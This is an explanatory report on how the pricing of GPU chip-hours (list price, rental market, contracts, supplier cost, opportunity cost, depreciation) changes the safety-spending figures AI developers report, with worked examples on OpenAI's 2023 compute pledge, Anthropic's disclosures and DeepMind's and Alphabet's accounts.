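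GPU rents in general have held up far better than owners had reason to expect. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that rents for every GPU it tracked were 9% to 143% higher than if they had declined evenly over six years, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

Epoch AI published a fuller model in May 2026 for a one-gigawatt data centre owned by a large US cloud company. Besides hardware and energy, it includes the building, land, maintenance, staff, taxes and water. It also includes the cost of the money tied up in the hardware, so every $100 spent on servers and networking adds $24 to the annual cost. Servers account for 60% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

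Epoch AI puts the annual cost per megawatt at $8.5 million with Nvidia's newer GB200 systems. An earlier version of the model, which used H100s, put it at $10.8 million. A server with eight H100s draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, according to Nvidia figures cited by Lyceum, so a megawatt supports about 780 chips. Dividing the $10.8 million by 780 chips and the 8,760 hours in a year gives roughly $1.60 per chip-hour. If the supplier can rent out its chips only 80% of the time, each rented hour costs it about $2.

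The assumed life of the hardware can nearly double the estimated cost of an hour. Epoch AI's total for the GB200 data centre is about $7 billion a year if the equipment lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three. SemiAnalysis' figures for the similar GB300 imply roughly 480 chips per megawatt. At that ratio, the cost is $1.70 or $3.10 per chip-hour. AWS charged $10.58 for a GB200-hour in August, more than three times the higher estimate.

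### Opportunity cost

Opportunity cost measures what a developer gives up by using a chip-hour, while the other methods measure what someone pays or spends for it. This cost equals the income the chip-hour would earn in its best other use, minus any costs that only that use would add. The calculation leaves out rent because the developer pays it either way. Opportunity cost is the right method for judging how much a developer gives up when it runs a safety experiment.

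The cost of using a chip for an experiment depends on whether spare capacity exists. If the chip would have sat idle, the experiment costs the developer almost nothing. If the chip would have served customers but the developer can rent another for $3, the experiment costs $3, however much the customers pay. Only when no more chips are available does the developer lose the revenue from those customers.

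That last condition seems to have held for much of 2026. In March, SemiAnalysis reported that customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for Nvidia's B200 on AWS and that all the market's new capacity was already booked until August or September. When the firm looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked were sold out. SemiAnalysis helps AI companies find chips, so it isn't a neutral observer, but Ornn's data, which Andreessen Horowitz used, also show H100 rents rising by 35% over the year. Anthropic's statement to investors about excess demand is also consistent with a shortage.

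Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of the lost revenue. In the first half of 2026, it earned $6.84 for each dollar it spent on serving customers, or about $5.50 after partner fees and marketing. If an H100-hour costs $2.74, using that hour for safety research instead of serving customers would cost Anthropic about $15 in lost revenue.

This is an average, and the last hour is probably worth less, because a developer short of chips serves its best-paying customers first. Some of the rest are subscribers on a flat monthly fee, so letting them use a little more brings in no extra revenue. But customers who keep running into limits may leave for good, which would lose the developer more than one hour's revenue.

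The value of an hour also depends on the type of chip. SemiAnalysis claims that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips now produce 30 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) per second as the H100's generation did a year earlier. If that is even roughly right, revenue per hour differs greatly between chips, and an hour on an old H100 could be worth far less than $15 to a developer that serves customers mostly on newer chips.

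A developer that turns customers away while it runs research has in effect decided that the research is worth at least as much as the lost sales. If it divides its chips sensibly, the last hour of compute is worth about the same in each use, so the revenue from that hour is a fair guide to the value of research too. This applies even if safety research mostly competes with other research, where an hour spent on a safety experiment may delay a training test without reducing that day's revenue. Developers may not divide their chips that well, though, which would make revenue a less reliable guide.

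An hour of compute used for safety research costs Anthropic no more than the price of replacing it. If Anthropic could have bought more short-term compute at, say, $5 an hour, then each hour used this way would have cost it $5. The $15 estimate holds only if no more compute was available to buy.

### Can anyone audit an opportunity cost?

The main objection to opportunity cost is that nobody outside the developer can check it. An auditor can compare a contract price with an invoice and a market price with a rental index, but there are no records of sales that never happened. The developer has to estimate which product would have used the hour, how busy its service was at the time and how many customers would have left. It could defend a wide range of answers, and if it wants to appear to sacrifice a lot for safety, it has a reason to choose a high one.

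The method also fails when applied to more than a small amount of compute. At $5.50 per dollar of compute, the estimated $5.93 billion of compute that Anthropic had left for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 would be worth about $33 billion, twice the company's revenue for the period. Anthropic could not have earned that by using all of that compute to serve customers, because it would have run out of customers willing to pay current prices long before reaching that amount.

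This objection is strong enough to keep opportunity cost out of audited accounts, but the concept is still useful because invoices document part of it. When a developer buys capacity at short notice, it expects another hour to be worth at least what it pays. The invoice price is therefore a lower bound on the opportunity cost at that moment, and an auditor can verify it.

### One H100-hour under each method

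| Method | Price per H100-hour | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| List price, on demand | $6.88 | AWS price in Holori, April 2026 |
| List price, reserved block | $5.97 | AWS price in IntuitionLabs, October 2026 |
| Market rental price, completed rentals | $2.74 | EconoTimes, 16 October 2026 |
| Market rental price, one-year contract | $2.10–2.70 | SemiAnalysis, April 2026 |
| Contract price | No public figure for H100s alone; $5.27 averaged with newer chips | Calculated from Anthropic's terms with SpaceX, June 2026 |
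| Supplier cost | About $1.60 | Calculated from the earlier H100 model that Epoch AI cited in May 2026 |
| Opportunity cost when chips are scarce | About $15 | Calculated from Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 and the $2.74 market price |

The on-demand list price is more than four times the supplier's cost, and the opportunity cost is about nine times the supplier's cost. This order can change. In October 2025 some customers were signing one-year contracts at $1.45 an hour, slightly below the estimated supplier cost. In a glut, the opportunity cost would fall from the highest figure to the lowest, because the chip would otherwise sit idle.

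### How an assumed $2 became DeepSeek's training cost

The best-known dollar figure for training a model came from an assumed price. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its model DeepSeek-V3 had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. DeepSeek multiplied this by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour to get $5.576 million. It trained the model on its own cluster, so it probably never paid anyone $2 an hour. Its technical report states the assumption openly, but many news stories repeated the result as what DeepSeek had spent.

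The $2 rate was a reasonable market price. SemiAnalysis puts one-year H100 contracts at $1.90 to $2.10 an hour in the last quarter of 2024. On-demand H100s then cost $2.85 to $3.15 an hour, and at those prices the same training run would have cost $7.9 to $8.8 million. At the 2026 prices in the table, it would cost $4.5 million at supplier cost, $7.6 million at the price of completed rentals and $19.2 million at AWS's on-demand list price.

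The figure also covers only the final training run, a problem that a different price would not have fixed. DeepSeek said it left out earlier research and experiments. For other models, Cottier and colleagues estimate that total development took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run, with a median of 2.2. If DeepSeek-V3 was typical, its development took about 6.1 million chip-hours, or $12.3 million at the same assumed $2 per chip-hour.

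## How does the pricing method change a developer's safety figure?

Safety spending covers staff and compute, and the pricing method changes only the compute figure. A higher price per chip-hour always raises safety spending in dollars. It also raises the developer's total spending, so the safety share (safety spending divided by a stated total, such as all research spending) can go up or down.

### Higher spending, lower share

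Let L be a developer's total staff cost for research and L_s the part that goes to safety staff. Let h be the chip-hours that all its research uses, h_s the chip-hours that safety work uses, and p the price of a chip-hour. Then:

safety spending = L_s + p·h_s

safety share = (L_s + p·h_s) ÷ (L + p·h)

Suppose a developer's research staff cost $1 billion a year, including $100 million for safety staff. Its research uses 1 billion chip-hours, including 20 million for safety. Safety work accounts for 10% of the staff cost but 2% of the chip-hours.

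At $3 per chip-hour, the developer spends $160 million on safety out of a total of $4 billion, or 4.0%. At $1.50, it spends $130 million out of $2.5 billion, or 5.2%. At $6, it spends $220 million out of $7 billion, or 3.1%. With the same people running the same experiments, moving from $1.50 to $6 raises safety spending by 69% and cuts the safety share by about 40%.

The share falls as the price rises because it is a weighted average of 10% and 2%. The weight on the 2% is compute's part of the total budget, p·h ÷ (L + p·h). At $1.50 that weight is 60%, so the share is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%. At $6 the weight is 86%, so the share is much closer to 2%. The share would be 10% if chips were free, and it would not fall below 2% at any price.

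More generally, the share changes with p at the rate (h_s·L − h·L_s) ÷ (L + p·h)². A higher price raises the share only if h_s/h is greater than L_s/L, meaning that safety work accounts for a larger fraction of the chip-hours than of the staff cost. If the two fractions are equal, the price does not affect the share. The table adds a second developer with the same staff, whose safety work uses 200 million chip-hours instead of 20 million.

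| Price per chip-hour | Total spending | Safety spending, first developer | Safety share, first developer | Safety spending, second developer | Safety share, second developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $2.5 billion | $130 million | 5.2% | $400 million | 16.0% |
| $3 | $4 billion | $160 million | 4.0% | $700 million | 17.5% |
| $6 | $7 billion | $220 million | 3.1% | $1.3 billion | 18.6% |

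Prices range more widely in practice than in the table. If an H100-hour were priced at $15, roughly its opportunity cost in 2026, the first developer's safety spending would be $400 million and its safety share would be 2.5%.

These calculations hold the number of chip-hours fixed. This is right for comparing pricing methods, because the developer has already run the experiments, but if rents actually fell, a developer would probably use more compute. Even so, part of any trend in a published share will come from prices alone. The midpoint of SemiAnalysis' range for one-year H100 contracts was $3.05 an hour in the first half of 2023, $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. If the first developer had changed nothing over those years and valued its compute at these prices, its safety share would have risen from 4.0% to 5.0% and then fallen to 4.4%.

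Doubling everyone's pay has exactly the same effect on the share as halving the price of a chip-hour, so it would raise the first developer's share at $3 per chip-hour from 4.0% to 5.2%. This matters at companies that pay staff partly in stock, because the cost of a researcher then depends on how the company values that stock.

A developer that wants to look generous could quote its safety spending at list price and its safety share at contract price. The first developer might then announce $220 million and 5.2%, and could defend each number separately. Readers who have both figures can catch this by dividing the spending by the share, which should give the developer's total spending. Here it gives $4.2 billion, which matches neither the $7 billion total at $6 nor the $2.5 billion total at $1.50.

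### When does a share of compute depend on price?

If every chip-hour has the same price, that price doesn't affect safety's share of compute spending, which leaves out staff. The share is p·h_s ÷ (p·h), which reduces to h_s/h. The first developer therefore devotes 2% of its research compute to safety at any price. This is a good reason for a company to state a promise as a share of compute rather than a dollar amount.

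The price cancels out only if safety work uses the same mix of hours as everything else, and the mix could differ in at least three ways.

Safety researchers may get older chips. If a developer used A100s for safety work, which took 2% of its chip-hours, and H100s for everything else, safety would account for 0.6% of its compute by value at AWS's August 2026 prices of $1.48 per chip-hour for A100s and $5.19 for H100s. The share by value is probably fairer here, because an H100 does much more calculation in an hour.

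The way a developer values credits can raise or lower safety's share of its compute spending. Suppose a developer uses 100 million chip-hours. It pays $2 each for 90 million and covers the other 10 million, all used for safety work, with credits from its supplier. If it treats the credits as free, safety accounts for 0% of its compute spending. The share is 10% if it values those hours at $2 like the rest, and 25% if it values them at a list price of $6.

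When a developer buys short-term capacity at a higher price, its safety figure depends on which team is assigned the expensive hours. The developer in the earlier example bought 100 million chip-hours at $2 and 50 million at $5. If safety work uses 6 million of these hours, it accounts for 4% of the chip-hours, but its share of the cost is 2.7% if the developer assigns it only $2 hours and 6.7% if it assigns it only $5 hours. When teams share a pool of machines, neither assignment reflects a physical division of the hours, so the average price is the sensible choice unless the developer can show that it bought particular hours for a particular team.

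### What did OpenAI promise in 2023?

OpenAI made the best-known pledge of safety compute on 5 July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it announced a team to work on the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, which it hoped to solve within four years. It committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

Two weeks later Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, told Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that "secured" covered all the compute OpenAI had access to at the time and everything it had ordered. The base for the 20% was therefore larger than the compute then running, but OpenAI fixed it in July 2023, so later purchases would not add to it.

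OpenAI published neither a number of chips nor a dollar value with the pledge, and the wording leaves room for interpretation. For example, a hypothetical developer might have 50,000 chips running on the day of its promise and another 50,000 on order that arrive a year later.

| Reading of the promise | Chip-hours over four years | Value at $1.50 | Value at $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all the chips, for as long as the developer has them | 613 million | $920 million | $3.7 billion |
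| 20% of the chips already running | 350 million | $530 million | $2.1 billion |
| 20% of what all the chips can do in one year, spread over four | 175 million | $260 million | $1.1 billion |

Leike's explanation rules out the middle row but not the other two. The highest value in the table is 14 times the lowest, because the price changes the value by a factor of four and the interpretation of the promise changes it by a factor of 3.5.

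According to one source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The team didn't know whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

Late delivery reduces the value of the promise even if the number of chip-hours stays the same, because the chips age. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a chip keeps about 72% of its value from one year to the next. At that rate, if a developer delivers 1% in each of the first three years and 17% in the fourth, the compute is worth about a third less than if it delivers 5% every year. Rents have held up better than that since 2023, so the actual loss would be smaller.

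The promise could also mean a fifth of the dollars OpenAI had agreed to pay its suppliers. The number of chip-hours would then depend on the transfer price, which is what the company charges its safety researchers internally for compute. A budget of $600 million buys 255 million chip-hours at $2.35, the middle of the one-year contract range in March 2026, but only 87 million at AWS's on-demand list price of $6.88. Nothing in the announcement or in Leike's explanation suggests that OpenAI had a dollar amount in mind, and a share of chip-hours is the more natural reading.

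### A fixed base in a growing company

Wiblin's listener worried that 20% of the compute secured by mid-2023 would soon be a small part of the total, which is true if a developer's compute doubles every year. A fifth of its starting compute is then 10% of the total after one year, 5% after two and 2.5% after three. Over all four years, it is 5.3% of the compute the developer used.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. A fifth of that would be $1.4 billion. Senator Elizabeth Warren, in *Letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren*, put the company's later spending commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, or an average of $175 billion a year. The $1.4 billion would be 0.8% of that average.

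Leike replied that the pledge should be compared with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, the work of making AI systems follow human intent, and that by this standard it was an increase of much more than three times. This fairly answers whether OpenAI was doing more than before. But the listener had asked whether safety work would keep up with the rest of the company, and a pledge tied to a fixed base can't ensure that.

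Public accounts of the pledge soon dropped the word "secured". In July 2024, five senators asked in the US Senate's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024) whether the company would honor its commitment to dedicate 20% "of its computing resources" to safety research and, if not, for the actual percentage. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was upholding the commitment, which he said covered "the computing resources we had secured". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) paraphrased this as 20% of "its computing resources". In a post that NDTV reproduces, Altman also didn't mention that the pledge covered only compute already secured when it was made. Anyone who read only the later versions would reasonably expect a fifth of OpenAI's current compute, which is a far larger promise.

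The purpose of the compute also became broader. The 2023 announcement was about aligning superintelligence, which OpenAI described as additional to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. In 2024 Altman wrote of "safety efforts across the entire company". If those efforts include the existing product work, the 20% could include compute that OpenAI was already using before it made the promise.

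"Secured" would be even less precise today, because developers now book capacity many years ahead. A fifth of the compute that Anthropic recorded as an expense in the first half of 2026 would be $1.8 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity, and a fifth of that is about $21 billion a year. A fifth of the $807 billion in agreements that The Indian Express cites would be $161 billion over roughly a decade, although some of those agreements are conditional.

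### How much compute did OpenAI's safety team get?

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that its share was far lower. OpenAI reassessed compute budgets every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between, but OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, ten months after announcing it.

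A later New Yorker investigation found that the team got only about 1% to 2% of the compute, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew.

The choice of pricing method is unlikely to explain the gap between 2% and 20%. If the team had 2% of the chip-hours, OpenAI would have to price those hours at about 12 times the rate for everyone else's to reach 20% by value. Even pricing the team's hours at list price and everyone else's at supplier cost gives a ratio of only about four for an H100, which would turn 2% into roughly 8%. Since the team reportedly had the oldest chips, a correct valuation would put its share below 2%.

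How the promise is read explains more. If it meant 5% a year, the team was due a quarter as much each year. If the 1% to 2% refers to OpenAI's compute in 2024 instead of the 2023 base, 2% could even equal the promised 5% of the base, but only if OpenAI's compute had grown to 2.5 times the base. That seems unlikely within ten months, because the base already included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received.

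OpenAI's best defence is that it never promised the compute to this team. The announcement supports this, since OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute. Leike made the same point soon afterwards. He told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the compute would go to the team's effort "or to the effort of aligning superintelligence", and he told Wiblin that another team might spend much of it when scaling up a method.

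The defence would be stronger if there were evidence that other teams received the compute. Leike was in a position to know what the company meant by the pledge, and when he resigned he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources agreed that there was a shortage, though one disagreed with the others about when it began.

On a literal reading, OpenAI could still deliver the full amount, because the four years run until July 2027. If the promise meant 20% each year and OpenAI devoted 1.5% to the problem in the first year, it would have to average 26% over the other three. If the promise meant 5% a year, it would have to average about 6%. Outsiders can check little before the last year if a company can leave most of its promise unfulfilled until then.

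The shortfall also changes how a higher compute price would affect OpenAI's combined safety share. Suppose the team accounted for 5% of the company's research staff cost. With 20% of the chip-hours, it would have resembled the second developer in the table above, and a higher price would have raised its share of research spending. With 2%, it resembled the first developer, and a higher price would have lowered that share.

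### Later disclosures

Anthropic's figure of 6% of research compute for safety work is easier to interpret than OpenAI's pledge because it describes compute already used and states what the percentage is a share of. The 12% for research driven by AI systems covers part of the same compute, so the two figures shouldn't be added together.

The sample covers only one week in July. A large training run that week would make the safety share lower than usual, and testing a finished model before release would probably make it higher.

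The dollar value of the 6% depends on the pricing method. If the July week was typical, and Tom's Hardware's estimate of $5.93 billion for the first half of 2026 covers roughly the same activities, safety compute cost Anthropic about $356 million over the half-year. At an opportunity cost of $5.50 for each dollar of compute, it was worth nearly $2.0 billion. At list prices, it would be worth $712 million if those prices were twice what Anthropic pays. Safety's share of research compute is 6% under all three methods, provided that safety researchers use the same mix of chips and contracts as their colleagues.

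The safety percentage also depends on which total it is measured against. The same $356 million is 4.0% of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute for all purposes, including serving customers. That percentage could fall as Anthropic's sales grow, even if safety's share of research compute stays at 6%.

Adding staff costs would most likely raise Anthropic's safety share above 6%, because safety researchers probably account for more than 6% of its research staff cost, given how central safety is to the company's identity. If so, a lower compute price would increase the safety share Anthropic reports but reduce the dollar figure.

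Some safety costs don't involve safety compute. The Indian Express reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Such a delay may cost a developer a lot in lost sales, but it adds nothing to the 6% because the chips presumably did other work in the meantime.

OpenAI has disclosed that it gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent safety research created by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The dollar figure is certain, but the amount of compute it buys depends on the price. If researchers spent all of it on H100s, they would get about 2.7 million chip-hours at the market price of $2.74 per chip-hour, but only 1.1 million at AWS's on-demand list price.

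## Why do the figures of different developers not compare?

Anthropic and OpenAI buy most of their compute, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI belong to groups that own large numbers of chips. They therefore account for the same experiment differently. A developer that buys a chip-hour records a price that covers the supplier's hardware, electricity, staff, borrowing and profit. A group that owns the chip records the purchase as an asset and spreads the cost over several years as depreciation. It records electricity and maintenance as it pays for them, and may charge its research lab a transfer price for using the machines.

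### Buying, owning and doing both

Capital spending leaves out nearly everything Anthropic pays for compute, so it is misleading to compare Anthropic with SpaceX on that measure. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). SpaceX put $7.7 billion of capital spending into its AI segment, which contains xAI and the social network X, in the first quarter, about 32 times as much as Anthropic per quarter. Anthropic's figure excludes its $8.95 billion compute bill for the half-year and the $321.4 billion of leases it had signed that had not yet started.

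Some profit measures leave out the cost of chips that a developer owns. SpaceX's AI segment had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, but a loss of only $1.2 billion on SpaceX's reported "adjusted EBITDA" measure. Depreciation and similar charges make up $3.6 billion of the difference. A developer that rents its chips from a cloud company can't exclude their cost this way, because rent is an ordinary operating expense.

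Few developers rent all their compute or own all of it. SpaceX blames part of its AI losses on cloud computing costs, so it evidently rents some capacity as well as owning some. Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. If it also buys the chips inside them, its recorded cost per chip-hour will probably fall, and its figures from before and after the change won't be comparable either.

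### What do DeepMind's UK accounts contain?

Anyone using the audited annual accounts of DeepMind Technologies Limited, the lab's UK company, to estimate its research spending will find very little compute in them. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 lists its information technology equipment at zero, because the company has written off the full original cost of £709,000.

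The company's electricity use also implies that the chips that train Google's models are somewhere else in the group. It reported 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating for the year, an average of about 845 kilowatts. That is enough to run only about 660 H100s at full power, even if its offices used nothing.

A company can still pay for machines that it doesn't own, through recharges (bills from other companies in the same group). DeepMind's administrative expenses were £1,114 million in 2024. Of this, £1,012 million was "staff costs and other related costs", which other Alphabet companies recharged to it because they formally employ its researchers. Only about £102 million remained for everything else, including any separate charge for compute. At 2024 exchange rates that is about $130 million. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's research compute for the same year, $5 billion,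 is nearly 40 times as large. Nobody should conclude from this that OpenAI's researchers used 40 times as much compute. (Some compute might also be hidden in the "other related costs", which the company doesn't itemise.)

The trend is just as misleading. DeepMind's expenses fell by 20% in 2024, although its staff costs rose by 22%. Costs other than staff fell from about £564 million to £102 million, and DeepMind attributes the overall decrease to lower recharges from the group. The accounts don't identify which charges fell, but compute is an obvious candidate. If Alphabet stopped billing the UK company for compute, the change in bookkeeping would look like a large cut in research.

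DeepMind's accounts contain a transfer price, but it is for the research DeepMind sells to the rest of Alphabet, not for the compute it receives. DeepMind earns its revenue from these sales and adds a margin to its fee. In 2024 it charged £1,325 million, which was 19% more than its administrative expenses. In 2023 the difference was 10%. A reader who took this revenue as the lab's research budget would therefore include a profit that one part of Alphabet pays to another.

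Groups set such prices largely with tax in mind, since tax authorities expect related companies to charge each other roughly what strangers would. DeepMind's auditor reviewed the transfer pricing policy and tested the recharge calculations, so the amounts are probably consistent with that policy. Outsiders can't repeat the check because DeepMind used an exemption in UK rules that lets it omit details of its dealings with Alphabet's wholly owned subsidiaries.

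The UK company is also only part of the lab. Google merged DeepMind with its Google Brain research division in 2023, and DeepMind reports that the merger did not affect the company's operations. Work by Google DeepMind staff elsewhere may not appear in the company's accounts at all.

### How does Alphabet divide its compute bill?

Alphabet runs its data centres centrally and charges their cost, including depreciation, to its business segments. It generally bases these charges on usage, headcount or revenue, according to its *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, which doesn't give a rate per chip-hour.

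Alphabet doesn't assign the staff and infrastructure costs of developing its general AI models to any segment. It reports them under "Alphabet-level activities", along with philanthropy, some corporate costs and certain fines. The whole category came to $16.8 billion in 2025, up 59% from the year before, and is at best a rough ceiling on the cost of central model development. The segments' costs include AI work on particular products and running models for their customers. Alphabet doesn't report spending on safety research separately.

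Meta discloses even less. Its annual report for 2024 splits the company into only two segments, one for its apps and one for virtual and augmented reality, and puts most of its AI costs in the first. An outsider would have to separate the cost of Meta's research compute from the cost of running Facebook and Instagram.

### The supplier's margin

Alphabet's segment figures give a rough idea of how much of a cloud bill is profit. In 2025, Google Cloud had revenue of $58.7 billion and operating income of $13.9 billion, or 24 cents per dollar of revenue. Another 38 cents went on employees and 39 cents on everything else, including infrastructure, offices and advertising.

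Suppose these averages applied to a chip-hour that Google sells for $3. The hour would cost $2.29 without the profit, and about $1.16 without employee costs as well. An internal research lab needs engineers to keep the machines running but no sales force, so its cost should be between the two. But the averages also cover office software, and Google may earn much more or less than 24% on chip rental to a large customer such as Anthropic.

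The margin also changes from year to year. Google Cloud kept 5 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2023 and 14 cents in 2024, so the gap between what customers paid and what the same computing cost Google would have widened on average, even if nobody had changed how they used the machines.

SpaceX's margin on Anthropic's contract is probably much larger. SpaceX's AI segment recorded $1.49 billion of depreciation and similar charges in the first quarter of 2026. Some of this relates to X rather than AI chips, since the segment already recorded $1.18 billion in 2023, when SpaceX put its compute capacity at zero gigawatts. Subtracting one quarter's worth of the 2023 charges leaves about $1.2 billion. Capacity averaged about 0.9 gigawatts over the first quarter of 2026, enough for 430,000 to 700,000 chips at 480 to 780 chips per megawatt, a range based on server power figures. Depreciation then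 comes to roughly $0.80 to $1.30 per chip-hour.

Anthropic pays an average of $5.27 per hour of compute in the same data centres. Even if electricity, staff and interest doubled SpaceX's cost, Anthropic would still pay at least twice that. A safety experiment on Grok, xAI's model, could therefore appear in the accounts at half the cost of an identical experiment that Anthropic ran in the same data centre.

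Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* gives a more dramatic estimate, which deserves less trust. It puts the payback time at 2.2 months, even at double the cost that SpaceX disclosed. If the payback comes from Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month, the disclosed cost was about $1.4 billion, or $4,200 for each of the 325,000 GPUs. An A100 alone sold for about $15,000 in 2020, so that cost can't cover the full price of the hardware.

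### In-house chips and launches at cost

An owner that buys its chips from Nvidia avoids the cloud company's margin but still pays Nvidia's. In recent years, Nvidia has kept more than 70 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs. Google also avoids Nvidia's margin when it uses its own TPUs, though it still pays partners such as Broadcom. Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of the TPU v4 in two ways, and the estimate based on the price of an equivalent GPU is more than five times the one based on manufacturing costs. Two groups could therefore own chips of similar power and write off amounts that differ by a factor of five.

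Part of that difference comes from where the cost of chip design is recorded. Nvidia has to recover its engineers' pay through the price of its chips. Under US accounting rules, Google records its chip designers' pay as a research expense when they do the work, so it mostly stays out of the recorded value of the chips. Someone comparing the figures carelessly could even count chip design as part of Google's AI research but leave it out of other developers' research.

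SpaceX already counts launches of its own Starlink satellites at cost. It records no revenue between segments for these launches, which made up 122 of its 170 in 2025, and adds their cost to the value of the satellites. It expects to give a significant amount of launch capacity to its AI segment, and it wants to put data centres in orbit. If it keeps the same rule, the cost of its orbital chip-hours will include launches at cost, while a competitor that hired SpaceX to launch similar hardware would pay the full commercial price.

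### How long do companies write off servers?

Server owners choose how many years to spread a server's cost over, within limits their auditors accept. The table gives the periods from the companies' annual reports for years up to 2024. The last column applies each period to hypothetical hardware that costs $37,500 per chip and depreciates by the same amount every year.

| Company | Write-off period | In force from | Depreciation per chip-hour |
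|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 6 years | January 2023 | $0.71 |
| Microsoft | 6 years | July 2022 | $0.71 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | January 2025 | $0.78 |
| Amazon | 5 years for some servers, 6 for others | January 2025 | $0.86 or $0.71 |
| DeepMind's UK company | 2 to 3.3 years | 2019 or earlier | $1.28 to $2.14 |

DeepMind's short depreciation period makes no practical difference because its equipment is already fully written off. Among the large owners, depreciating hardware over five years instead of six raises its annual cost by 20%.

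In January 2025 Meta lengthened the period over which it depreciates its machines, and expected this to cut its depreciation for the year by about $2.9 billion. That same month Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers, citing the faster pace of AI development, and expected this to reduce its operating income by about $0.7 billion. Both policies can be reasonable, since the companies use their machines differently and nobody knows how long current chips will stay useful. But Meta's policy lowered its reported compute cost by billions without any change in its machines or research.

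The depreciation period matters most once it ends, because the owner of an A100 then records no further depreciation on it. The electricity costs about 5 cents an hour, while AWS charged $1.48 an hour to rent the same chip in August 2026. Even if the building and maintenance raised the owner's cost to 15 cents, a customer paying AWS's list price would record about ten times as much. A group that gave its oldest chips to safety researchers could therefore report very little spending on safety compute, even if the researchers used the chips heavily.

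### Contract dates, discounts and interest

Developers can also pay different prices for the same compute. CoreWeave lists an H100 at $6.16 an hour, and its maximum discount would lower that to $2.46, so two customers could report bills that differ by a factor of 2.5 for the same usage.

Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, so its bill in one year partly reflects prices from the year before. An owner's costs reflect even older prices, because depreciation depends on what it paid for the chips, sometimes five years earlier. When H100 rents rose by 35% over a year, a customer renting month to month had to pay the increase, while an owner's depreciation stayed the same. The gap between their costs would therefore be larger in 2026 than in late 2025, when rents were near their lowest.

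A developer with finance leases records part of its costs as interest instead of compute. On Anthropic's $161.2 billion of Broadcom rent, the interest would be about $46 billion if the leases carried 9%, the rate on Broadcom's notes, and Anthropic paid in five equal yearly installments. A cloud customer making the same payments would record all $207 billion as compute.

An owner that pays for its chips in cash records no interest on them. Its shareholders give up the return they could have earned on that money elsewhere, but accounting rules don't count that lost return as an expense. A cloud company has to earn such a return from its customers, so a buyer's compute cost includes it. This difference would remain even if every company wrote off its servers over the same number of years and sold compute without a profit.

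### Two developers with the same research

Two hypothetical developers that do exactly the same work illustrate the combined effect. Like the first developer in the safety-share example, each spends $1 billion a year on research staff, including $100 million for safety, and uses 1 billion chip-hours, including 20 million for safety. Developer A buys its chip-hours at $3 each. Developer B belongs to a group that owns the chips and bears a cost of $1.50 per chip-hour.

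A reports safety spending of $160 million, or 4.0% of its research spending, and B reports $130 million, or 5.2%. A therefore ranks first by dollars but second by safety share, even though both developers have followed their accounts correctly. The difference disappears when their compute is valued at any common price. At the $2.74 market price for an H100, each spends about $155 million, or 4.1%.

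Two developers' figures can also match when their real efforts differ. A would match B's 5.2% if it used 36 million of its chip-hours for safety, 80% more than B. B would match A's $160 million if it used 40 million chip-hours, twice as many as A.

B's parent can also change the result through an accounting choice that has no effect on research. If B's $1.50 price includes the write-off of $37,500 of hardware per chip, extending the write-off period from five years to six lowers the price to about $1.36. B's safety spending then falls to $127 million, and its share rises to 5.4%.

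The choice of allocation method has a much larger effect. Suppose safety staff are 10% of B's research headcount, and the parent divides B's $1.5 billion of research compute between teams by headcount, one of the methods Alphabet uses for its segments. The parent then assigns the safety team $150 million of compute costs instead of $30 million, and B reports $250 million of safety spending, or 10%, for the same 20 million chip-hours.

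Even figures that match may not be comparable. In the four models for which Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs, researchers accounted for 29% to 49% of development cost with stock included, and 19% to 33% without it. That implies stock was nearly half of their pay. If B left out stock and its staff costs halved, it would report $80 million of safety spending out of $2 billion, or 4.0%. A and B would then report the same share, but only because the effect of B's cheaper compute offsets the effect of leaving out stock.

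### When one comparison ranks them both ways

The pricing method can change which developer appears to have spent more on training. Using cloud rental prices, Stanford's 2024 AI Index put the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra at $191 million, more than twice the $78 million it gave for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues used supplier cost instead and put Gemini Ultra at $30 million, a quarter less than their $40 million for GPT-4.

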